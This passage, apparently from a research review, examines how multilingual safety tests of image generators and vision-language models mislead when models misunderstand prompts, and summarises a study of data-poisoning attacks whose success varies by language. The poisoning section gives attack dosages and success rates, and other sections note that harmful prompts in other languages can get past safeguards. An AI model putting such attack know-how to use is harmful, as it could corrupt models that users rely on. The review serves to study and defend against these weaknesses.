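| suit | Chinese | to be suitable | +0.32 | −0.06 |
| milk | Japanese | any kind of milk, or a breast | +0.21 | +0.03 |
| table | Chinese | a table of figures | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| rock | Japanese | rock music | +0.10 | −0.03 |
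| bike | Japanese | motorcycle | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Stable Diffusion 2 gained little from most of these corrections because, as Saxon and colleagues note, it understood little Chinese or Japanese.

The small change for "bike" has a different cause. AltDiffusion drew motorcycles for the wrong word and bicycles for the right one, but CLIP's similarity scores for the two hardly differ. So translation errors, as well as comprehension failures, can go undetected in the scores. A safety test that relied on the same kind of score might miss equally important differences, such as that between a toy gun and a real one.

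AltDiffusion's score rose by only about 0.03 on average across the 50 changed nouns. Keeping only the changes that helped would still raise the average for a whole language of 193 nouns by less than one point out of 100. The errors therefore barely affected the benchmark's overall results on which models can handle which languages. They matter much more for results on a particular noun, or on a harm category with a dozen prompts.

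Some of the proposed corrections lowered the models' scores. The Chinese list already had a good word for "men", and replacing it with one that means "many people" lowered AltDiffusion's score by about 0.41. Stable Diffusion 1.4's score fell by about 0.44 when *ave* replaced *pájaro*, though both are ordinary Spanish words for "bird". Stable Diffusion 2, however, gained 0.52 when *sándwich* replaced *emparedado*. Both are Spanish for a sandwich, but *sándwich* is nearly the English word, which is presumably why a model trained mostly on English did so much better with it. Because scores can differ this much between synonyms, a test that uses one translation per word partly measures the translator's choice.

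The automatic check against BabelNet didn't prevent the errors and sometimes reinforced them, since two automatic tools can make the same mistake. The confusion between stones and rock music also appeared in the Hebrew list, probably because BabelNet links the same wrong entries in both languages.

The team then deliberately tested ten wrong words in place of each noun in German, Indonesian and Hebrew, drawing them at random from the same list, so that "eye" might become the Indonesian word for "teacher". They measured how much the images improved when they restored the correct word. In languages a model handled well, the improvement closely tracked how much closer the correct word was to the intended meaning, but the link was weak in languages it handled very poorly. This test helps check comprehension because if replacing a word with an unrelated one doesn't change what the model draws,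 the model wasn't using the word.

### When the language outweighs the content

A model can also understand only part of a prompt, with the prompt's language influencing the rest of the image. In *SoS* ("surface over semantics"), Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) tested this with prompts whose language and content point to different places, such as a Finnish request for a photo of a German person. The surface is the prompt's language and script, and the semantics is the content requested. They combined 171 cultural identities with the words "person", "woman" and "man" in three short templates. Native speakers translated the resulting 1,539 prompts from English into 13 other languages, and seven open models generated one image for each.

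For the Finnish example, the score works like this:

*SoS score = similarity to the average picture of Germans − similarity to the average picture from Finnish prompts*

Both averages include pictures from all seven models. A negative score means the picture looks more like the language than like the person requested. The mean was negative for six of the seven models, ranging from −0.007 for Kandinsky 3 to −0.048 for Stable Diffusion XL. AltDiffusion's mean was +0.05, but its pictures still reflected the language more than the content in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which it had not been trained on.

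These numbers are small, and the averages are somewhat blurred because the average "German" includes pictures from prompts where the model ignored the word "German". Holtermann and colleagues also report that every model except AltDiffusion has a "strong" surface tendency in at least two languages. But they define "strong" as the lowest quarter of scores across all pairs of model and language, so about a quarter of the pairs had to qualify whatever the scores were. Human judgments provide better evidence. Three annotators from Germany, India and China chose the culture that best described each of 450 pictures. When the score indicated that the language had the stronger influence, their majority choice agreed 95% of the time.

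To find out what the language added, the team had another model describe the pictures and looked for words that were unusually common in one language. The results are often stereotypes. Finnish prompts gave snowy forests, with trees in more than 68% of one Stable Diffusion model's pictures. Chinese prompts to FLUX.1 produced 61.9% of the visual stereotypes about China in an existing dataset. (For Finland the dataset lists only the sauna, which no model drew, so these percentages can't be compared between languages.)

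The most worrying result for safety is that when Kandinsky 2.1 was given Chinese prompts for an ordinary person, the word "blood" appeared in the descriptions of about a quarter of its pictures. Japanese, Korean and Arabic prompts also led to pictures of people with scars and blood. A model that misunderstands a prompt can therefore still produce a harmful picture. A tester who sent this model violent prompts in Chinese would count some bloody pictures as successful attacks even if the model hadn't understood that the prompts were violent. To notice this, the tester would also need results from harmless Chinese prompts.

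Later work confirms that the prompt's language still matters, though the direction of the effect varies. *On the Limitations of Cross-Lingual Consistency in Multilingual Text-to-image Generation* (August 2026) introduced LingT2I, a benchmark with about 33,000 prompts in ten widely used languages that covers both the pictures' content and the text drawn inside them. The paper found unequal performance between languages, as well as patterns linked to each language's culture. *Where Culture Fades* reports almost the opposite problem from *SoS*, because non-English prompts often gave pictures that were culturally neutral or biased towards English-speaking countries. The two models it examined closely had knowledge of other cultures, but the prompts didn't activate that knowledge enough.

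The newest evidence suggests the effect may be weaker in current systems. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) prompted six of them with neutral scenes, such as a family setting the rules for their home, and scored the values the pictures conveyed, such as equality or hierarchy, on a scale from −1 to +1. On three commercial systems, switching from English to Chinese, Hindi or Thai typically changed a score by only 0.07 or 0.08. Changing the setting from the United States to China within an English prompt raised the hierarchy score by an average of 0.31 across all six systems.

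This doesn't directly contradict *SoS*, because a picture can keep the same family relations while the clothes and scenery change. Some services also translate prompts before the generator receives them. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that Google's Imagen 4 turned every prompt into English, as DALL-E 3 did. Lyu and colleagues also compared all four languages only on the commercial systems, because the open models did poorly in Thai and Hindi. The small effect was therefore measured in systems that understand the languages.

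### A low score that meant confusion

Researchers studying gender stereotypes have already faced the same problem as safety testers. In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024) built MAGBIG, a benchmark of 3,630 prompts in nine languages about 150 occupations and 20 adjectives such as "ambitious". They machine-translated the prompts using a fixed sentence structure, and native speakers reviewed and corrected them. Five multilingual models each generated 100 portraits per prompt, over 1.8 million in all, and a classifier labelled each face as male or female in appearance.

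The bias score is the average distance from an even split:

*bias = average over all prompts of |share of female-looking faces − 0.5|*

If 90 of 100 accountants look male, that prompt contributes 0.4 to the bias score. All five models were clearly biased in the languages they supported, though the strength of the bias varied between languages. MultiFusion, for example, was considerably more biased in Spanish than in French. Grammar didn't explain the pattern, since languages without gendered nouns also produced biased pictures. Describing the job without naming it, as in "a person who manages finances for others", reduced the bias on average but didn't remove it. It also produced pictures that matched the occupation less well.

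Two models, MultiFusion and AltDiffusion, also received prompts in languages outside their official training. Their bias scores there were much lower, close to what a coin flip would give. The pictures matched the prompts badly, and in some cases it took thousands of attempts to get 100 visible faces. The models were drawing nearly random pictures, which showed no consistent gender bias because they had little to do with the occupation. Friedrich and colleagues could recognize this only because they had also measured comprehension. From the bias scores alone, Japanese would seem a good choice for getting unbiased pictures from MultiFusion.

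### What a safety tester has to check first

A model can get a low unsafe score because it doesn't understand the prompts, so a tester has to measure comprehension separately. Five unsafe pictures from 100 Hindi prompts would be fairly reassuring if the model understood all 100, but alarming if it understood only ten.

If the word "shot" in a violent prompt is translated as the word for an injection, the model will draw a harmless picture, and the test will record a success for the safeguards even though the model did what the translated prompt asked. The error rates for CoCo-CroLa probably overstate this risk for full sentences, because a translation service that receives only the word "rock" has no context. But many prompts in I2P are closer to strings of keywords than to sentences, and slang for sex or drugs is harder to translate than a word like "tent". At least two fluent readers should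 therefore check each prompt, and it makes sense to test more than one translation of important words.

To check whether a model understands a language, the tester can send harmless prompts that use the same people, objects and actions as the harmful ones. The prompts must be harmless because a filter might otherwise block them before they reach the generator. People who know the language should judge at least some of the images, because CLIP barely distinguishes a bicycle from a motorcycle. If a model fails this check, a low unsafe score in that language is not evidence that the safeguards work.

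## Unsafe prompts translated into Chinese: seven open models compared

In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, from March 2026, Leng, Chu and colleagues gave seven open image generators the same harmful prompts in English and in Chinese. The two diffusion models produced no unsafe images from the Chinese prompts, while multimodal language models such as DeepSeek's Janus Pro still produced them about a fifth of the time. The diffusion models' perfect safety scores in Chinese likely reflect their inability to understand the language.

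### The models and the prompts

The diffusion models are Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and a faster "Turbo" version of it. The multimodal language models are ByteDance's Bagel, DeepSeek's Janus and Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U. All seven date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not hold for the best generators of late 2026.

Leng and colleagues used five sets of English prompts. Three came from existing sources: 404 prompts from the Lexica archive, 500 toxic posts from the message board 4chan, and 220 prompts from I2P. For the fourth set, they put each of 30 phrases into the same sentence template. The phrases covered sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. For the fifth, they expanded those 30 prompts by hand into longer, complete sentences about the same subject and action.

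Only the set of long prompts has a Chinese version. The team translated it with Google Translate, and bilingual speakers reviewed and corrected the results, so serious translation errors are probably rare.

Each model made ten images per prompt, or 300 images in each language, with no external filters. OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier, labelled every image as safe or unsafe. It was chosen by comparing classifiers' labels with those of two people, who had labelled 400 generated images and settled their disagreements by discussion. The Moderation API matched their labels on 89.2% of the images, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and Stable Diffusion's own image filter on 59.0%.

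### The scores in both languages

On the long English prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had an unsafe score of 0.280 (84 of 300 images) and the Turbo version 0.200 (60 of 300). The five multimodal language models scored between 0.300 and 0.613.

On the Chinese versions, both diffusion models scored zero. Janus scored about 0.18, Janus Pro about 0.20 and VILA-U about 0.24.

Leng and colleagues read the zeros as comprehension failures, and it is hard to think of another explanation that fits:

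- A safeguard outside the model can't have blocked the images, because there were no external filters.
- Both models can draw the harmful content, since they did so from the English prompts.
- A bad translation would have affected every model, but Janus, Janus Pro and VILA-U produced unsafe images from the same Chinese sentences.

Stable Diffusion 3.5's text encoders probably explain the failure. They are versions of CLIP and T5, which ByteDance replaced in Seedream 2.0 because they handle Chinese poorly.

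A score near zero can also result from safeguards. Leng and colleagues ran the English prompts on DALL-E 2, which scored 0.010 on the long ones according to the Unsafe Diffusion classifier. They attribute this largely to the filters on OpenAI's service, which reject many requests before the model generates an image. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has almost the same score on the Chinese prompts, but because it doesn't understand them.

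### Damaged images from English prompts

The team also looked for comprehension failures in English. Two people examined images from the seven models and marked those that were damaged (garbled or corrupted). The two diffusion models had damage rates of 80.0% and 66.0%, while no multimodal language model exceeded 4.5%. The labellers agreed on 89.6% of the images, so differences in their judgement can't explain a gap this large.

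Harmless prompts produced garbled pictures at similar rates, which suggests that the garbling is not a safeguard developers trained into the models to block harmful requests.

The diffusion models clearly handle most English prompts well enough for people to use them, but they seem to have trouble with abstract or colloquial wording. Leng and colleagues give a crude sentence full of slang as one example. The scores on the 4chan posts fit this explanation. With an image filter on, the diffusion models scored 0.027 and 0.014 on those posts, while the multimodal language models scored between 0.100 and 0.369. An English safety test can therefore contain comprehension failures too, particularly if its prompts come from places where people write carelessly.

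This is indirect evidence about the zeros for Chinese prompts. It shows that these two models produce harmless garbage when they can't interpret a prompt, and Chinese should be harder for them to interpret than English slang.

Leng and colleagues also tested whether the multimodal language models had high scores because they add harmful details to a prompt before drawing it. They asked Bagel, Janus and Janus Pro to rephrase the long English prompts and measured the toxicity of the results with Google's Perspective API, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.368 to 0.247 for Bagel, 0.210 for Janus and 0.117 for Janus Pro. A model may not treat a prompt the same way when it draws as when it is asked to rephrase, but the result doesn't support this explanation, and the team dropped it.

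### English was still the worst case

Leng and colleagues stress that multimodal language models can follow harmful prompts in other languages, which gives attackers more options. They put less emphasis on how far the scores fell. Janus Pro's score dropped from about 0.6 in English to 0.20 in Chinese.

Janus and VILA-U also produced a smaller share of unsafe images in Chinese. Even with an image filter removing some of the unsafe pictures, they scored 0.373 and 0.460 on the long English prompts, about twice their unfiltered Chinese scores. For these three models, an English-only test would have overestimated the share of unsafe images in Chinese, as the argument for testing in English predicts.

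But that argument also depends on how well prompt filters work in other languages, and this experiment had no prompt filters. Janus Pro was about three times as likely to produce an unsafe image from an English prompt as from a Chinese one, so Chinese would become the riskier language if a filter let through more than about three times as large a share of the Chinese prompts. For example, if the filter let through 10% of the English prompts, it would have to let through more than about 30% of the Chinese ones. For Janus and VILA-U, the ratio is at least about two. These estimates assume that the prompts that pass the filter are as likely to produce unsafe images as the ones it blocks, which may not be true.

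Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced no unsafe images from these Chinese prompts, so even a filter that missed everything in Chinese would not make Chinese riskier than English. This was because the model couldn't interpret the prompts, so the result is not evidence about safeguards and would probably not hold with a better text encoder. Diffusion itself doesn't make a model safe in Chinese, since Lens and Qwen-Image are diffusion models that follow Chinese prompts well. Both of the diffusion models that received Chinese prompts in the experiment come from Stability AI and use the same kinds of encoder, so the experiment in effect compares generators that can process some Chinese with generators that can't.

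It's less clear why Janus Pro's score fell. It may have understood a third of the Chinese prompts as well as the English ones and the rest not at all. Or it may have understood nearly all of them but tended to draw milder scenes, perhaps because its Chinese training captions came with milder pictures. More training in Chinese would raise the score towards the English level in the first case, but might not in the second. Testing the model on harmless Chinese prompts would help to distinguish these explanations. It would also show whether Janus Pro tends to add blood when the prompt doesn't call for it, as Kandinsky 2.1 did in Chinese. If so, part of its score of 0.20 would be unrelated to the harmful requests.

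The share of Chinese in each model's training data doesn't easily explain the results. VILA-U uses Llama 2, a language model that Meta trained overwhelmingly on English text, while Janus and Janus Pro use a DeepSeek language model trained on large amounts of both English and Chinese. Yet VILA-U produced at least as many unsafe images from the Chinese prompts as they did. A small share of Chinese text may be enough for a model to sometimes follow such prompts. But the three models also differ in size, design and training images, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

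### How much 30 prompts can show

Thirty prompts is a small sample, even with ten images for each. Images made from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so 300 images carry less information than 300 separate prompts would. In the worst case, where the ten images from each prompt are all safe or all unsafe, a score of 0.20 has a margin of error of about 0.14 either way. The order of Janus, Janus Pro and VILA-U in Chinese could therefore easily be due to chance, but Janus Pro's drop of about 0.4 is too large to be.

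None of the 30 Chinese prompts led either diffusion model to produce an unsafe image, but with so few prompts, the true rate for similar prompts could still be as high as about 10%. The prompts cover five kinds of content, with about six prompts for each, which is too few to tell whether violent prompts, for example, still produce unsafe images after translation more often than hateful ones.

The classifier's labels differed from people's on about one image in nine. It seems to raise few false alarms on harmless pictures, since it flagged none of the 600 that the diffusion models made from Chinese prompts. False alarms alone therefore probably don't explain the other models' scores in Chinese. The classifier may still have missed some harmful images, especially any that were offensive in ways only a Chinese viewer would notice.

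Leng and colleagues repeated the English part of the test in two ways, once with an image filter in place and once with Unsafe Diffusion as the classifier. Here are the unsafe scores for the long English prompts:

| Model | Moderation API, image filter on | Unsafe Diffusion, no filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.190 | 0.383 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.150 | 0.337 |
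| Bagel | 0.327 | 0.613 |
| Janus | 0.373 | 0.313 |
| Janus Pro | 0.443 | 0.657 |
| TokenFlow | 0.300 | 0.397 |
| VILA-U | 0.460 | 0.443 |

With the image filter on, every multimodal language model still scored higher than both diffusion models. The team reports the same trend with the second classifier. It holds for most models, but Janus scored lower than both diffusion models, and TokenFlow scored only slightly higher than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. FLUX.1-schnell, a diffusion model the team added, also scored higher than Janus with this classifier, at 0.350. The claim that multimodal language models are riskier in English therefore depends partly on which classifier you trust. The Moderation API's results matched people's judgments much more often, so its scores deserve more weight.

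The Chinese result looks more reliable because it rests on a larger difference in scores. A different classifier might put Janus at 0.12 or 0.25 in Chinese, but the gap would close only if it also rated many of the diffusion models' pictures as harmful. There is more uncertainty about languages with much less text online, such as Bengali or Amharic.

### "Safety-by-failure" in 12 languages

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, from June 2026, covers 12 languages, including Bengali. Malik, Naseer and Khan studied models that read images and answer in text, and found the same pattern as in the Chinese experiment. They call it "safety-by-failure", meaning that a model gives no harmful answer because it didn't understand the harmful question.

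Their study has an advantage over tests of image generators, because a refusal in words is easy to identify. A model that refuses to help with a crime has evidently recognised that the question was about one. Malik and colleagues therefore measured both the share of unsafe answers and the share of refusals in each language. When both are low, the model has probably misunderstood the questions.

The comparison covered three models: PALO, Parrot and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. PALO and Parrot learned most of their languages late, through fine-tuning on instructions in ten languages for PALO and six for Parrot. Qwen3-VL started from a language model that was already strong in many languages, and its training included multilingual data at several stages. In the simplest test, each model received a harmful question as text and a plain black image.

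PALO and Parrot gave unsafe answers to between 24% and 33% of the questions in widely used languages such as English, Spanish, French and Chinese. PALO's rate was 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, and Parrot's was 11% in Turkish. The models rarely refused in these languages either. Many answers described things that weren't in the black image, repeated filler text or had nothing to do with the question.

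The evaluation counted all of this as safe. Malik and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, as the judge, and adjusted its instructions so that meaningless or repetitive answers would count as safe. That is reasonable if the aim is to count harmful answers, since gibberish doesn't help anyone commit a crime. But a model that produced only gibberish could then get a perfect safety score, and only its low refusal rate would show the problem.

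A second test put the harmful text inside the image as lettering, with a harmless written question. With English lettering, the unsafe rate reached 35% for PALO and 39% for Parrot. With Bengali, Hindi or Urdu lettering, PALO's rate was between 0 and 4%, and it hardly ever refused. When the researchers kept the lettering the same but made the written question easier for the two models to understand, unsafe answers became more common in several languages. This is good evidence that poor comprehension had kept the rates low.

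Qwen3-VL showed the opposite pattern. On the text questions, its unsafe rate was lowest in English, at 3%, and rose to 13% in Hindi and 16% in Bengali. An English-only test would have underestimated its unsafe rate in Bengali by about four fifths, while greatly overestimating PALO's.

These results also count against any simple rule linking a language's risk to its amount of training data. Bengali, which has much less text online than English, was among the safest languages for PALO, apparently because PALO understood it poorly. It was the least safe for Qwen3-VL, apparently because that model understood the questions but its safety training worked less well in Bengali.

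Malik and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-VL has genuine safety across languages, but their results don't fully support this. In the test with lettering, it refused 4% to 21% of the time and gave unsafe answers 5% to 16% of the time, depending on the languages. For every pair of languages, then, at least 63% of the answers were neither refusals nor unsafe. Some of these may have been sensible, harmless replies, but others may have been failures to read the lettering. Qwen3-VL does refuse more often than the other two models in weak languages, but such failures could still account for part of its good results.

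A model that misunderstands a prompt can appear safe even when the prompt has not been translated. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) tested 19 models on 2,676 problems that require reasoning about several images. Many of the answers labelled safe came from misunderstanding or were evasive, and models that were better at this reasoning could be more vulnerable.

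## Poisoned training data in ten languages: a direct test of training-language share

When someone asks an image generator for a harmful picture in a language it handles poorly, the result is usually harmless. But poor handling of a language seems to help attacks on the training data. In data poisoning, an attacker slips mislabeled image-text pairs into a model's training data, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs. If enough get in, people who later ask for a dog get a cat. Developers collect millions of training pairs from the web, too many to check by hand, so an attacker may not need access to a company's systems.

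In their poster *Why Do Non-English Languages Exhibit Higher Vulnerability to Data Poisoning Attacks* (NDSS security conference, February 2026), Kakebayashi and Mori measured how well such an attack works in ten languages. They also tested whether the amount of training data in a language predicts how vulnerable that language is.

### English poison, prompts in ten languages

Kakebayashi and Mori used Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, which date from 2022 and 2023. As in *Nightshade* (2023), an earlier study of poisoning in English, they fine-tuned the models, meaning they trained the finished models further on new data. This data contained 100,000 correctly labelled pairs and up to 1,000 poisoned ones, so at most about 1% of it was poisoned. They tried four harmless swaps: dogs became cats, airplanes became cars, cats became horses and pandas became sheep.

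All the poisoned captions were in English, like most captions on the web. The test prompts described the original subject, such as a photo of a dog, in English, Dutch, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. The models generated 1,000 images per condition. The attack succeeded if, for example, the Dutch prompt for a dog produced a cat. A CLIP classifier labelled the images, and its labels matched human inspection 91.2% of the time.

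Generating a cat instead of a dog is not a safety problem, but *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) found that poisoning can also make harmless prompts produce unsafe images.

On Stable Diffusion 2, the attack success rate was higher in all nine other languages than in English, even though the poisoned samples were in English. In Indonesian and Japanese, it passed 50% with 250 poisoned samples, about 0.25% of the new data. On Stable Diffusion XL, the rates in Portuguese and Spanish were closer to the English rate, but Indonesian, Japanese and Turkish were still highly vulnerable.

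Kakebayashi and Mori left out any combination of language and class that the unpoisoned model couldn't draw. This was sensible, because a model that already drew cats for the Indonesian word for "dog" would otherwise have counted as successfully poisoned. But they don't say which combinations they dropped, or how often a model had to fail before they dropped one. If a language lost its hardest class, its average covers three swaps instead of four, which makes it harder to compare with the others. The rule also restricts the results to words that the model understood at least partly before poisoning.

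### Training data or linguistic distance?

To explain the differences between languages, Kakebayashi and Mori compared the success rates on Stable Diffusion 2 at 500 poisoned samples with two possible predictors, the number of pre-training samples in each language and the language's linguistic distance from English. They calculated linguistic distance with lang2vec, a tool that describes languages as lists of numbers based on linguistic databases, and averaged three kinds of distance: syntactic (differences in word order and similar features), geographic (how far apart the speakers live) and genetic (how distantly the languages are related).

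A correlation (*r*) ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship. If more training data protected a language, the first correlation would be negative.

| Predictor of attack success | Correlation (*r*) | p-value | Approximate 95% interval for *r* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of pre-training samples | −0.388 | 0.303 | −0.84 to 0.37 |
| Linguistic distance from English | 0.858 | 0.003 | 0.45 to 0.97 |

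The poster gives the correlations and p-values but not the intervals or the number of languages. The number of languages follows from the other two figures, because the p-value of a correlation depends only on *r* and the number of data points *n*, through

*t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)*

For *r* = −0.388, nine languages give a p-value of 0.30 and ten would give 0.27. The correlations therefore cover nine languages, presumably all except English. The intervals then come from a standard approximation:

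*tanh(artanh r ± 1.96 / √(n − 3))*

Kakebayashi and Mori correctly report no significant correlation with the number of samples, but this doesn't show that training data is irrelevant. The interval includes −0.84, which would make the number of samples almost as good a predictor as distance. With only nine languages, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be significant. If the true correlation were −0.6, a study of this size would give a non-significant result about 60% of the time.

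The two results also don't prove that distance is the better predictor. Whether the difference between 0.858 and 0.388 is significant depends partly on how closely distance and the number of samples are correlated across the nine languages, which the poster doesn't report. If they are uncorrelated, a test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.16, so chance could easily explain it. If they are closely correlated, the same difference could be significant.

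There is a further problem with the sample counts, because Kakebayashi and Mori don't say which dataset they come from. Stable Diffusion's developers relied mainly on the English part of LAION-5B, so counts from the multilingual part would largely describe captions that the model never saw. A weak correlation would then be no surprise. (The poster is only two pages long. Waseda University's *A paper got accepted!* (2026) announced a conference paper by the same two researchers on the same subject for September 2026.)

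The choice of languages also makes an effect harder to find. All nine have plenty of text online, so the study can't show what happens in a low-resource language such as Amharic. Leaving out English removes the most obvious sign that training share might matter, because English would have provided the largest contrast in training data and was the least vulnerable language on Stable Diffusion 2. There are still good reasons to exclude it, since it was the language of the poison and a single extreme point could dominate the correlation.

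The results count against the simplest version of the idea, that a language's vulnerability depends only on its share of the training data. Japanese was one of the most vulnerable languages, even though it has more text online than Dutch.

### How solid is the link with distance?

The interval for linguistic distance is well above zero, so the relationship is probably not due to chance. Its strength is less certain because Kakebayashi and Mori could have calculated it in several ways. Lang2vec offers six ready-made distances, including some based on the sounds of a language, and they don't explain why they averaged these three. There are 20 ways to pick three out of six. If they had tried all 20 and reported the best, a strict correction would multiply the p-value by 20, from 0.003 to about 0.06. That correction would be too harsh because the combinations overlap heavily, and there is no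 sign that they searched this way. They also report the correlation for only one model and one amount of poison, although they tested two models with five amounts each.

A bigger concern is that the nine languages fall into two groups. Dutch, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish are related to English and come from the same part of the world. Indonesian, Japanese and Turkish are unrelated to it, and they are the three languages singled out as vulnerable in the poster. Much of the correlation may come from the gap between the groups. If so, any other trait that separates them would predict vulnerability about as well. One such trait could be the number of words a language shares with English. Alphabet doesn't separate the groups cleanly, because Indonesian and Turkish also use Latin letters. Adding Hindi or Persian, which are related to English but spoken far away and written in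 other scripts, would help separate these explanations.

### Why poor understanding might help the attacker

Kakebayashi and Mori trace the vulnerability to the text encoders, which in both models are based on the mostly English CLIP. They tested whether the encoders give the word for "dog" similar embeddings in every language by plotting the embeddings of prompts for dogs, cats, airplanes and pandas. They used t-SNE, a method that converts long lists of numbers into points on a flat map, keeping close neighbours together where possible. The Indonesian, Japanese and Turkish prompts clustered by language instead of with the other languages' prompts for the same animal or object.

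The map is a helpful illustration but weak evidence, because t-SNE often distorts the distances between clusters. Similarity between the original embeddings would have been a better measure. Saxon and Wang's benchmark of everyday nouns provides some independent support, since Stable Diffusion 2 also did worse on it in Indonesian and Japanese than in Spanish and German.

It is still not obvious why misaligned embeddings would make poisoning easier. During the attack, Kakebayashi and Mori trained only the image generator, not the encoder. The generator learned to draw a cat when it received the embedding of an English caption about a dog. This change affected Japanese more than Dutch, even though you would expect it to spread most to embeddings similar to the English one, and the Dutch embeddings are more similar.

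Their explanation is that misalignment may prevent the model from learning robust features for these languages. One possibility is that the generator has seen so many correct English captions about dogs that a few hundred wrong ones hardly weaken its connection between the word "dog" and images of dogs. Its connection for the Indonesian word may be much weaker to begin with, so even a small shift towards cats could change the picture.

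The 100,000 clean pairs may also affect the results. If their captions are in English, they reinforce the correct meaning of the English word "dog" during the attack, but may do little to reinforce the meaning of the Indonesian word. Repeating the attack with some of the clean captions translated into Indonesian would show how much this matters.

*TuBA* (2024) found that more powerful language models were more susceptible to poisoning that spreads between languages, so stronger language skills don't protect every kind of model.

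### Retraining the text encoder

To test their explanation, Kakebayashi and Mori fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on a million samples in Indonesian and a million in Japanese, then repeated the attack with 100 poisoned samples. They compared training only the encoder, only the image generator, and both.

| What they retrained before the attack | Attack success in Indonesian | Attack success in Japanese |
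| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 29.8% | 24.9% |
| Image generator only | 15.6% | not reported |
| Text encoder only | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Training both parts was only slightly better than training the encoder alone. The success rate in English was also 0.8%, so the retrained model was about as resistant in Indonesian as in English.

This is much better evidence for the encoder's role than either correlation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the effect nearly disappeared. With 1,000 images per condition, a drop of 29 points is too large to be sampling error.

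The remedy is also the best evidence in the poster that training data in a language matters. It gave the model a million more samples in Indonesian. The success rate fell by about half even when only the image generator was trained on them, and the problem almost disappeared when the encoder was trained on them. So the total number of samples in a language may be a poor predictor, because it doesn't show which component was trained on them.

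Kakebayashi and Mori report the remedy's effect for only 100 poisoned samples, an amount that hardly affected English. An attack large enough to work in English would presumably still work in Indonesian. Each language also needs its own retraining, so they want to look for defences that don't depend on the language. A million image-text pairs may be hard to find for many low-resource languages.

Results in English got only slightly worse. The FID, which measures how far the overall statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones (lower is better), rose from 13.3 to 15.3. The CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, fell from 0.318 to 0.313.

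Developers have retrained or replaced encoders before, but to improve understanding rather than resistance to attacks. *AltCLIP* (2022) describes the multilingual encoder behind AltDiffusion, one of the models in Saxon and Wang's benchmark. *PaMuk-Bench* reports that fine-tuning on its translated prompts closes most of the gap between English and six other languages, across tasks that include image generation. Researchers could easily run the poisoning attack on such models to see whether they are also more resistant, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

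A retrained encoder will also process harmful requests in the new language more accurately, so a developer who retrains one has to check that the prompt filter works in that language too.

### Experiments that changed the language of the training data

The cleanest test of training-language share would be to train image models that differ only in the language mix of their training data, then attack each one. No published experiment seems to have done this. The closest one changed the language of the captions but measured only image quality.

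Hu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Multilingual Models Pivot Zero-Shot Multimodal Learning across Languages*, built a version of Stable Diffusion that used a Chinese-English language model as its text encoder. They kept the encoder fixed and trained the connection between it and the image generator on captions in different languages. Then they tested the models with Chinese prompts:

| Captions in the first stage | Captions in the second stage | FID (lower is better) |
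| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | none | 15.1 |
| English | none | 10.9 |
| English | Chinese, unfiltered | 12.8 |
| English | Chinese, filtered | 10.7 |
| English | Chinese, filtered, plus translations from English | 9.6 |

The model trained only on English captions did better on Chinese prompts than the one trained only on Chinese captions. However, the English data was far more plentiful and probably better. Hu and colleagues trained on about two billion English image-caption pairs, whereas the largest public Chinese collection had 100 million, most of them with captions that didn't match the image. Adding unfiltered Chinese captions made the results worse. The experiment changed the quantity and quality of the data along with its language, so it can't isolate the effect of any of them.

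FID is also the wrong measure for safety or poisoning. It compares whole collections of pictures, regardless of which prompt produced each one, so a model that drew cats for dog prompts and dogs for cat prompts could get nearly the same score.

Other experiments come less close:

- Derakhshani and colleagues varied NeoBabel's training stages and the quality of its data, but they didn't compare different language shares.
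- *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) tested a model of the CLIP type and found that it learned more from filtered captions translated from other languages than from filtered original captions. The two sets also contained partly different images, so the benefit may have come from the pictures.
- *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that training in several languages generally improved accuracy in those languages without reducing it in English. The models in that study read images and don't draw them.

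### "No Safe Dose": the same question about unsafe images

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a well-controlled experiment on how training data affects harmful image generation, but they did not test the effect of language. They trained the same image model on datasets that differed only in size and in the share of unsafe images. They then gave each model 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 prompts meant to produce harmful images, and used the LlavaGuard classifier to judge the results.

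| Training images | Unsafe share | Number of unsafe images | Generated images judged unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.94 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5.0% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

The design separates the effect of the share of unsafe images from the effect of their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output when included in the large dataset and 26.2% in the smaller one, where they made up a larger share. With the share fixed at 1.2%, cutting the dataset from about 8 million images to 1 million made no significant difference. The model trained on only 100,000 images did worse, perhaps because its data had too little variety. Kakebayashi and Mori's correlation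 can't be used to separate the two effects, because within a single training set a language's share and its number of samples rise and fall together.

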